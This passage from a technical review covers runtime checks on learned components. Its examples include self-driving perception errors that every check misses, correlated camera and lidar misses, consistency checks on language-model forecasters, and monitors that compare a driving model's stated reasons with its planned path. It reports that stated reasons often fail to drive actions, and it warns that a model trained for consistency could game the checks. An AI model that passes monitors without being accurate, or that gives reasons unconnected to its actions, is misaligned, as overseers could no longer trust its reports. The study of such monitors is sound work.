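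Another remedy is to copy real errors. If a labelled recording shows that the detector lost a cyclist for 1.3 seconds behind a hedge, engineers can delete cyclists from its output in similar places for about as long. This makes the duration and the setting realistic, although the sensor data in the new scene may be better than in the original.

A small set of the network's own errors can serve as a control. Suppose the checks catch 80% of injected position errors but only 31 of 50 natural ones (62%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 74%). The injected errors were then probably too easy to catch. Neither Geissler and colleagues nor Rubaiyat and colleagues reports such a control, and it is unclear how well their results would carry over to natural faults.

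Reweighting can't account for types of error that nobody thought to inject. If such errors make up 5% of the total, the 53.5% coverage in the example could be anywhere from 51% to 56%, depending on how many of them the checks catch. But the 5% is a guess, because an injection test doesn't measure how common unforeseen errors are.

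## Errors that pass every check

Some wrong object lists fit everything the checks test as well as the correct list would, so better thresholds cannot catch them. Catching these errors requires evidence that the checks don't yet use.

### Two scenes with the same evidence

In a hypothetical example, a car drives along the same street on two nights. On the first night the road is empty. On the second, a pedestrian in dark clothing stands 30 m ahead, and the camera, lidar and radar detectors all miss her. On both nights, the current and earlier object lists are all empty, and the map is the same. Checks that use only the lists and the map therefore receive identical inputs.

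Let e be all the evidence that the checks receive, including the output under test. A check k is a function of e, so:

if e(empty road) = e(missed pedestrian), then k(e(empty road)) = k(e(missed pedestrian))

The check fires on both nights or on neither. If it fires, it catches an error on the second night but raises a false alarm on the first. This is true of a hand-written rule, a neural network and any combination of checks, because a combination is also a function of e.

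In practice, noise makes the evidence vary, so a check might fire slightly more often when there is a pedestrian. Let δ be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any set of evidence, which statisticians call the total variation distance. Then:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + δ

If δ is 0.05 and engineers accept false alarms on 1% of empty roads, no check can catch more than 6% of these missed pedestrians.

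Research on machine faults uses the same idea. *An Integrated Framework for Diagnosis and Prognosis of Hybrid Systems* (2013) compares the patterns of mismatch between measurements and a model. If two states of a machine produce the same pattern, the method groups them together without distinguishing them.

New evidence can distinguish the night with a pedestrian from the night without one. The raw lidar data may contain a few dozen points from the pedestrian, which a simple obstacle algorithm can find even if the neural network misses her. But if she is behind a parked van, the car's raw data may be the same as if nobody were there. Then only a sensor in another place, or a later view past the van, would help. Until then, the car can respond in a way that is safe in both cases, such as slowing down beside every parked van, whether or not anyone is behind it.

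### Objects that every sensor misses

Comparing sensors can reveal a missed object only if one of them detects it. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge that their checks between frames and between stereo cameras cannot find an error if the detector never detects the object.

Several sensors are likely to miss the same partly hidden person. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) examined how three camera detectors and three lidar detectors handled pedestrians in nuScenes. Occlusion strongly affected all six, especially the camera detectors. Raw lidar points, an unexplained lidar shadow or a roadside sensor with a better view could reveal such a pedestrian.

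An earlier detection is useful evidence too, but trackers don't keep it for long. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped car. The moving car's tracker drops the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, the nine misses take 0.9 seconds. Once the track is dropped, the object list is the same as if the stopped car had never been there, so a check can catch the error only if it stores deleted tracks.

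### The deer scenario

Antonante and colleagues simulated a case in which an alarm stopped although the error continued. A car running Baidu's Apollo approached a deer crossing a straight road. The radar detected the deer but the camera missed it, so the test that compares the two failed. The monitor correctly identified the camera as the source of the error and raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision.

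As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres, neither the camera nor the lidar detected it, so their lists matched, no test failed and the alarm stopped. When the deer came back into the radar's view, the alarm returned.

The first alarm came early enough for the car to stop. Shortly before the collision the car was travelling at 8.43 m/s, and braking at 6 m/s² could have stopped it in 1.4 seconds, or about 6 m. But if the car had slowed only while the alarm lasted, it could have sped up again towards the deer. The team repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather. On average, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms, though ten runs of one scene are too few to estimate how often false alarms would occur elsewhere.

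*Diagnosis of Switching Systems using Hybrid Bond Graph* (2013) describes a similar gap in a machine that switches between four modes. A fault in one component is detectable in only two of them, so a fault that begins in another mode stays hidden until the machine switches to one of those two.

Antonante and colleagues suggest that the test could take into account that a deer outside the radar's view has probably not disappeared. The software would have to keep track of where the deer might be. If a deer can run at 10 m/s, it could be anywhere within 10 m of its last known position after one second, and within 30 m after three. This estimate helps when the radar loses the deer briefly, but the possible area soon covers too much of the road to be useful. The estimate stays useful for much longer if the object is a parked car.

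### Stable errors that look like real objects

Checks over time look for sudden changes, so an error that stays the same from frame to frame can pass them. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a nuScenes scene in which the detector missed a car directly ahead in the same lane for 38 frames, or 19 seconds at two labelled frames a second. In the same scene, a ghost object lasted 24 frames, or 12 seconds.

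The ghost required braking at only 1.46 m/s², but over 12 seconds that adds up to a speed loss of 17.5 m/s. Two other ghosts in the scene required braking at about 6 m/s² but lasted only three frames, so the speed loss was about 9 m/s each. A flicker check would therefore have been least likely to catch the most disruptive ghost. The analysis covers errors in a detector's output but not checks on that output, so a second sensor might still have exposed the ghosts.

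A life-size cardboard figure outside a shop would be harder to catch. It is as tall as a person, stands on the ground and reflects laser light, so the camera and lidar detectors could both report a pedestrian. A thermal camera would probably expose the error, because cardboard doesn't give off body heat. Recordings from other days could also help if they show the figure in exactly the same place, since a pedestrian would have moved.

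### Slow drift and errors within tolerances

A slow drift in reported positions can pull the track along with it, as in the earlier gating example, but a fixed reference can expose the drift. If a parked car's reported position moves 2 m away from a lamp post while the raw lidar data show no change in the gap between them, the reported position is wrong.

Every tolerance also lets some errors through. In the Apollo experiment, the position test reports an error only if two sensors place the same object at least 2.5 m apart. If the camera places an oncoming car 2.4 m too far to one side, the test passes, even though the error can put the car in the wrong lane when lanes are 3.5 m wide. The evaluation used the same limit, so it would have counted this output as correct.

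Errors that are each within tolerance can also add up. Suppose the network reports the car ahead as 0.5 m further away and 2 m/s faster than it really is. The lightweight monitor by Buerkle and colleagues would probably accept both values, but after 2.5 seconds the predicted position is 0.5 + 2 · 2.5 = 5.5 m too far ahead. Comparing the reported speed with the distance covered over a full second would reveal a difference of 2 m.

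### Wrong classes with the right size and motion

If a network classifies an ambulance as an ordinary van, the ambulance's size, speed and path are all plausible for a van. The predicted path may also be right, but the self-driving car won't make way. Apollo's class test fires only if two sensors report different classes, so it passes if both report a van. A microphone that picks up the siren would expose the error, and so would a check for flashing lights over several camera frames.

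### Opposite errors that cancel

A missed object and a false detection cancel out in Apollo's object count, and the position test doesn't always reveal them. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting 1 m from a post. The lidar detects her, but the camera misses her and reports the post as a pedestrian. Both sensors' lists contain one pedestrian, and the positions are only 1 m apart, so the outputs pass all three tests.

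If she then walks away from the post at 1.4 m/s, the position test doesn't fire until she is 2.5 m from it, which takes about another second. Comparing the velocities in the two lists could expose the error sooner, because one "pedestrian" is walking and the other is standing still.

Errors can also cancel within a single entry. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 85 pixels high at a distance of 20 m. If a low wall hides her legs, the network may draw a box only 60 pixels high and report her at 28 m. The implied height is 60 · 28 / 1,000 = 1.68 m, so the size check passes. The lower edge of the box is also higher in the image, as it would be for a more distant pedestrian on a flat road, so a ground-contact check might pass as well. A lidar distance measurement would expose the error.

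### Errors with a shared cause

Two sensors can agree on a wrong answer if they depend on the same part, the same clock or the same data.

**Calibration.** If a knock turns a roof frame that holds both the camera and the lidar by 1°, both sensors place an object 40 m away about 0.7 m too far to one side. Comparing their object lists shows no difference. But when the car drives straight ahead, parked cars should pass parallel to its path, and with this error their reported positions shift sideways by 17 cm for every 10 m the car travels. Temperature changes may also cause a shared error. Possenti and colleagues' sensor-fault taxonomy cites separate studies of calibration drift from temperature changes in lidars and radars, though the two sensors need not drift in the same direction.

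Suppose the camera and lidar data both arrive 0.2 seconds late, and the software records the arrival time as the time of measurement. At 12 m/s, a car is then 2.4 m closer to any stationary object directly ahead than the camera and lidar object lists indicate, but the two lists still agree with each other. Timestamps from clocks inside the sensors would reveal the delay. The software could also compare the images with the yaw-rate sensor, because in a turn the scene in the images would start rotating 0.2 seconds after the sensor registered the turn.

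**Training data.** *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compares the original labels of four image datasets, including KITTI, with revised ones and finds that far more objects are missing from the originals. If labellers often leave out people who are partly behind parked cars, a network can learn to treat such people as background. A camera network and a lidar network trained on the same labels can both learn this mistake. Test data with the same gaps would hide it, because missing an unlabelled person doesn't count as an error. Independent labels would reveal it, and an obstacle-detection algorithm that doesn't learn from labels could catch it on the road.

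If a network and a check use the same outdated map, the network can report a lane that no longer exists and the check can accept it. A separate prediction based only on camera images could expose the error.

Deliberate manipulation can also produce errors that are consistent across sensors, and Nascimento and colleagues cite research on attacks against camera and lidar together.

### How correlation affects joint misses

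Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss her with probability p². If the misses have a correlation ρ, the probability is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

This follows from the definition of correlation, which is the difference between P(both miss) and p², divided by p(1 − p). A correlation of 0 means that P(both miss) equals p², and a correlation of 1 means that the detectors always miss the same pedestrians.

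With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, the probability that both detectors miss a pedestrian is 0.0001 + 0.3 · 0.0099 = 0.00307, about 31 times what it would be if their misses were independent. When one detector misses a pedestrian, the other also misses her about 31% of the time, rather than 1%.

The better the detectors, the more correlation matters compared with independence:

| Each detector misses | Both miss, independent | Both miss, ρ = 0.3 | Ratio |
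|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.307% | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.030% | 301 |

Cutting each detector's miss rate from 1% to 0.1% would make joint misses 100 times rarer if the misses were independent. If their correlation stayed at 0.3, joint misses would become only about ten times rarer.

Voting between three sensors has the same weakness. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work on BMW's first eyes-off driving system, which operates in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. Assuming the sensors fail independently, Werling and colleagues estimate that the vote fails in 0.0011% of cases. If they tested only the complete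 system, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support this figure, 100 times as many as in the example.

If just the two less reliable sensors had a correlation of 0.3, the vote would fail in at least 0.074% of cases, 67 times the estimate. Werling and colleagues describe independence as an assumption for a first analysis and recommend modelling shared causes. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and makes the road slippery, so treating the two effects separately could underestimate the risk.

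### Measured correlation between networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often neural networks make errors on the same inputs. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or the subjects of small photos, and varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights.

| Training data | Error correlation, letters | Error correlation, photos |
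|---|---|---|
| Same images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights hardly affected the correlation. Using separate images reduced it somewhat, but it remained far above zero. Using different views reduced it more, to an average of about 0.25 when five networks each received a three-dimensional digit from a different angle.

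The researchers also sorted the letters and photos into eight groups by how certain the two networks were. The correlation was 0.99 to 1.0 in the most certain group and 0.23 to 0.45 in the least certain. When both networks were highly confident, they were almost always right or wrong together, so comparing their answers would have caught hardly any of these errors. Some of the apparent errors may have been images with wrong labels, which would raise the measured correlation.

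Gottschalk and colleagues then trained two networks to avoid making the same mistakes. For the letters, a mild version of this training reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and slightly improved the accuracy of the networks' combined answer. A stronger version brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%, so there were about three times as many errors.

These were simple tasks with one answer per image. Finding pedestrians in traffic is harder, and camera and lidar data differ more than two views of the same digit do. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that their figures do not directly apply to real sensors.

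### Joint misses by camera and lidar

Berk and colleagues (2018) listed measuring how far errors depend on each other between sensor technologies among the problems that were not fully solved. More recent data now cover camera and lidar. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

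| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Using different sensors helps, since the correlation near the car is far below the 0.57 to 0.74 that Gottschalk and colleagues measured between networks using the same kind of image. But the misses are not independent at any distance. Within 10 m, the camera misses 18.7% of all objects but 33% of those the lidar misses. Both detectors miss 23% of cars, 37% of pedestrians and 46% of bicycles.

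The miss rates are high partly because the test is strict. A detection counts only if, seen from above, the overlap between its box and the real one is more than 30% of the area the two boxes cover together. If a pedestrian's box is 0.7 m long, shifting it lengthwise by about 0.4 m makes the detection a miss, although a planner might still brake for the pedestrian. The test also includes objects that are far away, partly hidden or nowhere near the car's path. A complete driving system would therefore miss a much smaller share of the objects that matter.

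The correlation is harder to apply to other systems. Both detectors probably learned from the same nuScenes labels, so the figures don't separate the effect of the sensors from that of the training data. Cao and colleagues did not include radar, which could detect some objects that cameras and lidars miss, as it did with the deer. They also tested only whether detectors found real objects, so their figures don't measure how often a camera and a lidar report the same nonexistent object.

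### Why independence is hard to prove

Testing two detectors separately and multiplying their error rates takes far less data than testing the combination, but engineers must first show that the correlation between the detectors' errors is low enough. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing this takes about as much data as separate testing would save.

Suppose two detectors may both miss the same pedestrian in at most one in a million encounters. If their misses are independent, their miss rates multiply, so each detector can miss one pedestrian in 1,000. This multiplication is roughly valid only if the correlation between their misses is no larger than about 0.001. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing with 95% confidence that it is below this limit takes about 4 million encounters. Testing the pair directly against the one-in-a-million target takes about 3 million encounters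 without a joint miss.

Comparing two detectors' outputs requires no ground-truth labels, but different error rates can produce the same rate of disagreement. Suppose two detectors report whether there is a pedestrian ahead, and they disagree in 2% of frames. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, each is wrong in about 1% of frames, and both are wrong in about 0.01%. But each could instead be wrong in 3% of frames, with both wrong in 2%. They would still disagree in 2% of frames, but they would both be wrong about 200 times as often as in the independent case.

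Additional sensors can narrow down the possibilities, but only with assumptions about how the sensors' errors depend on each other. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, used artificial data to test reliability estimates that rely on such assumptions. The estimates were correct when the assumed statistical model was suitable, but the model's suitability is hard to check without ground truth.

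## Checks for learned components without physical constraints

Checks on object lists rely on physics for both their conditions and the evidence to test them. The conditions, such as the top speed of a runner, hold regardless of the network's output. The evidence is available because real objects reflect laser light, block the view and move only a little between frames. Forecasts, diagnoses and texts obey no such laws, so engineers have to find both the conditions and the evidence elsewhere.

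### What can replace physics

| Source of the condition | Example | When a correct output can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and probability | The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100% | Never, if the two questions really are opposites |
| Equivalent questions | A chess position keeps its value when the two players swap sides | The two versions differ in a detail that matters |
| Monotonic relations | A worse criminal record never helps a suspect get bail | The rule ignores a relevant circumstance |
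| Domain rules | A heart-rhythm diagnosis does not switch back and forth within 30 seconds | The patient is an exception |
| Agreement between stages | A driving network that announces a left turn plans a path to the left | The check misreads the text or the path |

The laws of probability are stricter than most physical limits. The probabilities of an event and its negation can never total 115%, whereas a real crash can exceed a limit on deceleration. Domain rules are looser because they describe what experts consider normal. For instance, the heart-rhythm rule that Kang and colleagues used comes from a European medical guideline.

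Independent evidence for checking these components' outputs is harder to find than rules. An object detection can be checked against the lidar scan, which does not depend on the network, but a forecast is usually checked against another forecast from the same network.

### Forecasts of 60% and 55%

Suppose a forecasting program gives a 60% probability that a parliament will pass a bill by June and, in a separate session, a 55% probability that it won't. These add up to 115%, so they can't both be right. Their errors total at least 15 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more. A reviewer can establish this without knowing anything about the bill or waiting until June.

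The check doesn't show which forecast is wrong. If the true probability is 60%, the second forecast is wrong. If it is 45%, the first is wrong, and if it is 10%, both are. If the program had forecast 90% and 10%, it would have satisfied the check even if the bill had no chance.

Software can correct the pair by moving both numbers to the nearest consistent values, 52.5% and 47.5%. The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, shows the effect of this correction. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better.

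| Outcome | Forecasts | Score for "passes" | Score for "doesn't pass" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | original | 0.160 | 0.303 | 0.463 |
| The bill passes | repaired | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.451 |
| The bill doesn't pass | original | 0.360 | 0.203 | 0.563 |
| The bill doesn't pass | repaired | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.551 |

Making the two forecasts consistent improves their total score by 0.011 whether or not the bill passes, but it doesn't guarantee a better score on the original question. If the bill passes, that score worsens from 0.160 to 0.226.

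### Tests on chess, forecasts and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for model errors on tasks where people can't easily judge a single answer. Under each of its rules, if several inputs are related in a known way, the true answers must also be related in a known way. If the model's answers break a rule, at least one of them must be wrong.

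One study first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human and rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Swapping the two players' sides should leave the rating unchanged, and in 400,000 positions it changed by more than 0.25 in only about 0.01% of cases. Rotating or reflecting 200,000 artificial positions without pawns produced a change that large in 0.6% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move the program had recommended.

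For forecasts, they tested two OpenAI language models of the time:

| Check | Test set | What counts as a strong violation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 pairs | the sum is more than 20 points away from 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 questions, three rewordings each | answers differ by more than 20 points | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 50 quantities, five future years each | the order over time is clearly wrong (rank correlation below 0.6) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
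| Bayes' rule | 51 pairs of events | the two sides of the equation differ by more than 4 points | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) · P(B) to equal P(B given A) · P(A), since both are the probability that A and B happen together. GPT-4's high failure rate on this check is partly due to a stricter threshold. The researchers took the square root of the difference between the two products before comparing it with 0.2, so a gap of 4 percentage points was enough to count as a strong violation. By contrast, assigning 60% to an event and 55% to its negation would not count as a strong violation of the negation rule.

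Random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. Instructing GPT-4 to write the opposite question and answer both questions reduced negation failures to 2.9%, but paraphrase failures rose from 13 questions to 18 and Bayes failures from 30 pairs to 35. These increases could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixes the others.

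In the third task, GPT-3.5 made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects from US court data and for altered versions of each with a clearly better or worse record. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. The rule shows that these decisions are contradictory, but not who should get bail.

The number of violations a test finds also depends on which inputs it tries. A search that evolved difficult chess positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling. For a network that predicts human rights rulings, rewording a random fact of the case seldom changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the network weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

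### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were already known. It used ten consistency rules. For the negation rule, forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation just reach the threshold, so 60% and 55% fails. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed this check on 58% of pairs from forecasting platforms and 52% of pairs from news articles. These rates are higher than GPT-4's a year earlier, but the threshold was also about twice as strict.

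Some checks predicted accuracy well, including one that requires P(A) · P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). Across forecasters, the size of the violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters and point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which accounts for part of the correlation.

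They also built a forecaster that repairs its own answers, much as in the example of the bill. The repair made its answers more consistent on the rules it used, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

Newer models pass the simple checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven current models short sets of records and asked related questions in separate sessions. Suppose a model puts the chance that a news source is careful at 70%, and the chance that its report is true at 90% if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. These answers imply a 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 78% chance that the report is true. If the model answers 65% when asked directly, its answers conflict.

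GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculated values by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 points, respectively. Nearly all the models' answers added up to 100% where they should. The remaining conflicts arose mostly when a model had to infer something not stated in the records, such as whether a source was careful. A developer who used only the negation check would now find very little, much as a check on object lists loses coverage once retraining has removed the easy errors.

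Within every model, larger conflicts between the direct answer and the calculated value went with larger errors (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62), partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Which answer was more accurate depended on the model. When the two differed greatly for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the calculated value was closer to the truth in 64% of cases, whereas for Claude Haiku 5.5 the direct answer was better on average.

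In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee. If the forecasts are 60% that a bill passes and 55% that it doesn't, a bettor can sell a promise of €1 if it passes for 60 cents and a promise of €1 if it doesn't for 55 cents. The bettor collects €1.15 and, whatever happens, pays out exactly €1. A set of bets with a certain profit is called a Dutch book. The profit here is 15 cents on two €1 stakes, or 7.5 cents per euro staked, which matches the 7.5 percentage points each forecast has to fall to make the pair consistent.

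Fifteen models were asked for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with 14 questions per stock. The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent probabilities ranged from 0.2 cents per euro for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The rankings by consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91, although accuracy varied little, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

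Giving GPT-OSS-120B an irrelevant fact, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made its forecasts less consistent. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt made them almost perfectly consistent. But a model that is given all the questions together can adjust its answers to agree with each other, which leaves few inconsistencies for the check to detect. For the same reason, comparing a road-perception network's output with a map is a weak test if the network has already used that map.

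In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured how repair affects the accuracy of a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. They scored only the original questions, not the related ones they had generated for the checks.

| Method | Change in violations | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent values | −100% | −2.8% |
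| Let an untrained language model reconcile the answers | −100% | +4.0% |
| Average ten runs | −42% to −53% | −6.6% |
| Train a model to reconcile the answers and their reasoning | −83% to −86% | −9.3% |

Both methods that removed every violation did worse than plain averaging, which left about half of the violations in place. The trained model's gain shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% without the written reasoning behind each forecast, so most of the improvement came from information in the reasoning that the numbers did not contain.

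### Driving networks that explain themselves

Some driving networks, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce a sentence such as "slow down for the red traffic light" before they output a path, which is the set of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. A check can compare the text with the path even if the network has no object list.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model to output a scene description, a reason, a manoeuvre and a path, in that order. They then tested five links on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. One version of the model learned only from annotated examples. The others were trained further, either for path accuracy alone or for both accuracy and consistency.

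| Link that holds | Examples only | Trained for accuracy | Trained for accuracy and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and description | 48% | 52% | 69% |
| Description and reason | 69% | 73% | 86% |
| Reason and manoeuvre | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Manoeuvre and path | 60% | 74% | 83% |
| Reason and path | 43% | 59% | 71% |
| All five | 28% | 43% | 61% |

On average, links between two pieces of text held more often than links to the image or the path. A check that compared only the written stages would have missed most conflicts. Training for consistency raised the average path error by about 4% compared with training for accuracy alone.

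The judge in this test was a learned model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the link. If a judge wrongly rejected 10% of good links, independently of each other, only 0.9⁵ = 59% of perfectly consistent outputs would pass all five tests. The smaller network that rewarded consistency during training had itself been trained on Gemini's verdicts, so some of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini accepts.

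The researchers also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained for consistency responded correctly in both text and path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5. These numbers are too small to show a real advantage.

Even a perfect match between a model's stated reason and its path wouldn't show that the reason produced the path, because the network could compute the path separately. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewriting the reasons of four driving models and letting the models finish the path. Reversing or replacing the stated decision moved the path by at most 19% as much as blanking the cameras did.

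They also checked whether each path went to the side that the text had announced. AutoVLA's paths did in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155. They judged the side by the lateral position of the path's end point, which can mislead on a bend. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo announced a small move to the left and its path ended 6.6 m to the right. The road curved right, but within its lane the car had moved left, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. Some of Alpamayo 1.5's 84 apparent contradictions may be of this kind.

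Yu and colleagues built a monitor that checks, during driving, whether a model's path matches its stated reason. They collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, each containing a reason and a path. Human annotators found a third of the reasons unreliable, mostly because the text referred to something that wasn't in the scene. The researchers tested the monitor on the other 100 outputs, 26 of which had a path that did not match the reason. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 18 of the 26 mismatches from the path's coordinates alone and raised 15 false alarms on the 74 matching pairs. When the judge also received the path's position relative to the lanes on a map, the monitor caught 21 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms.

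Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe. Seven of them contradicted the stated reason, and the monitor with lane data flagged all seven. The other two matched the stated reason. With so few cases, 7 out of 9 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 40% to 97%. The test also excluded reasons that annotators had judged unreliable, and a moving car has no annotators to filter them out.

Reasons and paths can match because a language model often writes the reasons in the training data after seeing the path the human driver took. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, found severe hallucinations in 50% of reasons written this way, compared with 29% when the model couldn't see the path. In one case, the model justified a turn with a mandatory-turn sign that did not exist. Comparing the reason with the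 path would not reveal this error, but comparing it with the image could.

### When the network outputs only a path

Software can check a path against physics even when the network outputs no text or object list with it. Taking a bend with a radius of 10 m at 12 m/s, for example, requires a sideways acceleration of 12² / 10 = 14.4 m/s², far more than the 8 m/s² assumed earlier for tyres. Software can also test whether the path stays on the mapped road and whether it suddenly differs from the path planned a moment earlier. Yu and colleagues cite monitors for robot arms that check for such jumps between successive plans.

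None of these tests reveals a missed pedestrian, because driving straight on at a constant speed is physically possible whether or not somebody is standing in the road. The car needs a separate way to detect obstacles, such as the lidar algorithm in Perception Simplex. Software can then test whether the path would hit a detected obstacle, even without access to the driving network's own detections.

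Yu and colleagues tested a simple distance rule that raises an alarm if the car could reach another road user within two seconds. It performed worse than the monitor with text and lane data, flagging 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and 33 of the 91 safe ones, while the monitor flagged 7 and 18. Text can thus add useful information, but it doesn't enforce limits on a model. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), guaranteed limits on such models still come mainly from rule-based programs outside the network.

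### Coherence or truth

These checks rely on the same inference as a speed limit for pedestrians, which is that a violated condition indicates an error. Kang and colleagues use one format for rules about cars, faces and heartbeats. The premises differ in strength. For the forecasts of 60% and 55%, the premise is stronger than a speed limit because it has no exceptions. It is weaker for bail, where a court may know something that the record doesn't contain, and for driving, where a judge has to interpret free text.

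The opposing view is that without an independent reference, such checks test coherence, not truth. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts are perfectly coherent but useless. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, study whether a model's current prediction equals the expected value of its prediction after new data. They write that correcting a mismatch "removes inconsistency, not inaccuracy".

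The examples support this objection when an output passes a check. Forecasts of 90% for an event and 10% for its opposite are consistent but can be the wrong way round, and two of the nine unsafe paths matched the reasons given for them. But the objection doesn't apply to failed checks. If a program gives 60% for an event and 55% for its opposite, at least one answer is false because they add up to more than 100%.

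Defenders can also point to the correlations with accuracy, which are useful for comparing models that were not trained to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to pass the checks without becoming more accurate, so its consistency would no longer indicate accuracy.

Checks on physical quantities can also pass when the outputs are consistent but wrong. For example, comparing a parked car's reported position in successive frames doesn't reveal an error if every report is off by the same 2 m. Comparing the reports with the raw lidar data, which the network did not produce, exposes the error.

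Outside evidence can also show that a forecast is wrong. Suppose a model predicts that the men's 100 m world record will be 9.70 seconds in 2028, 9.66 in 2032 and 9.62 in 2036. These forecasts satisfy the monotonicity rule because the times fall, but all three are wrong because Usain Bolt ran 9.58 seconds in 2009. A program that looks up the existing record can reject them immediately.
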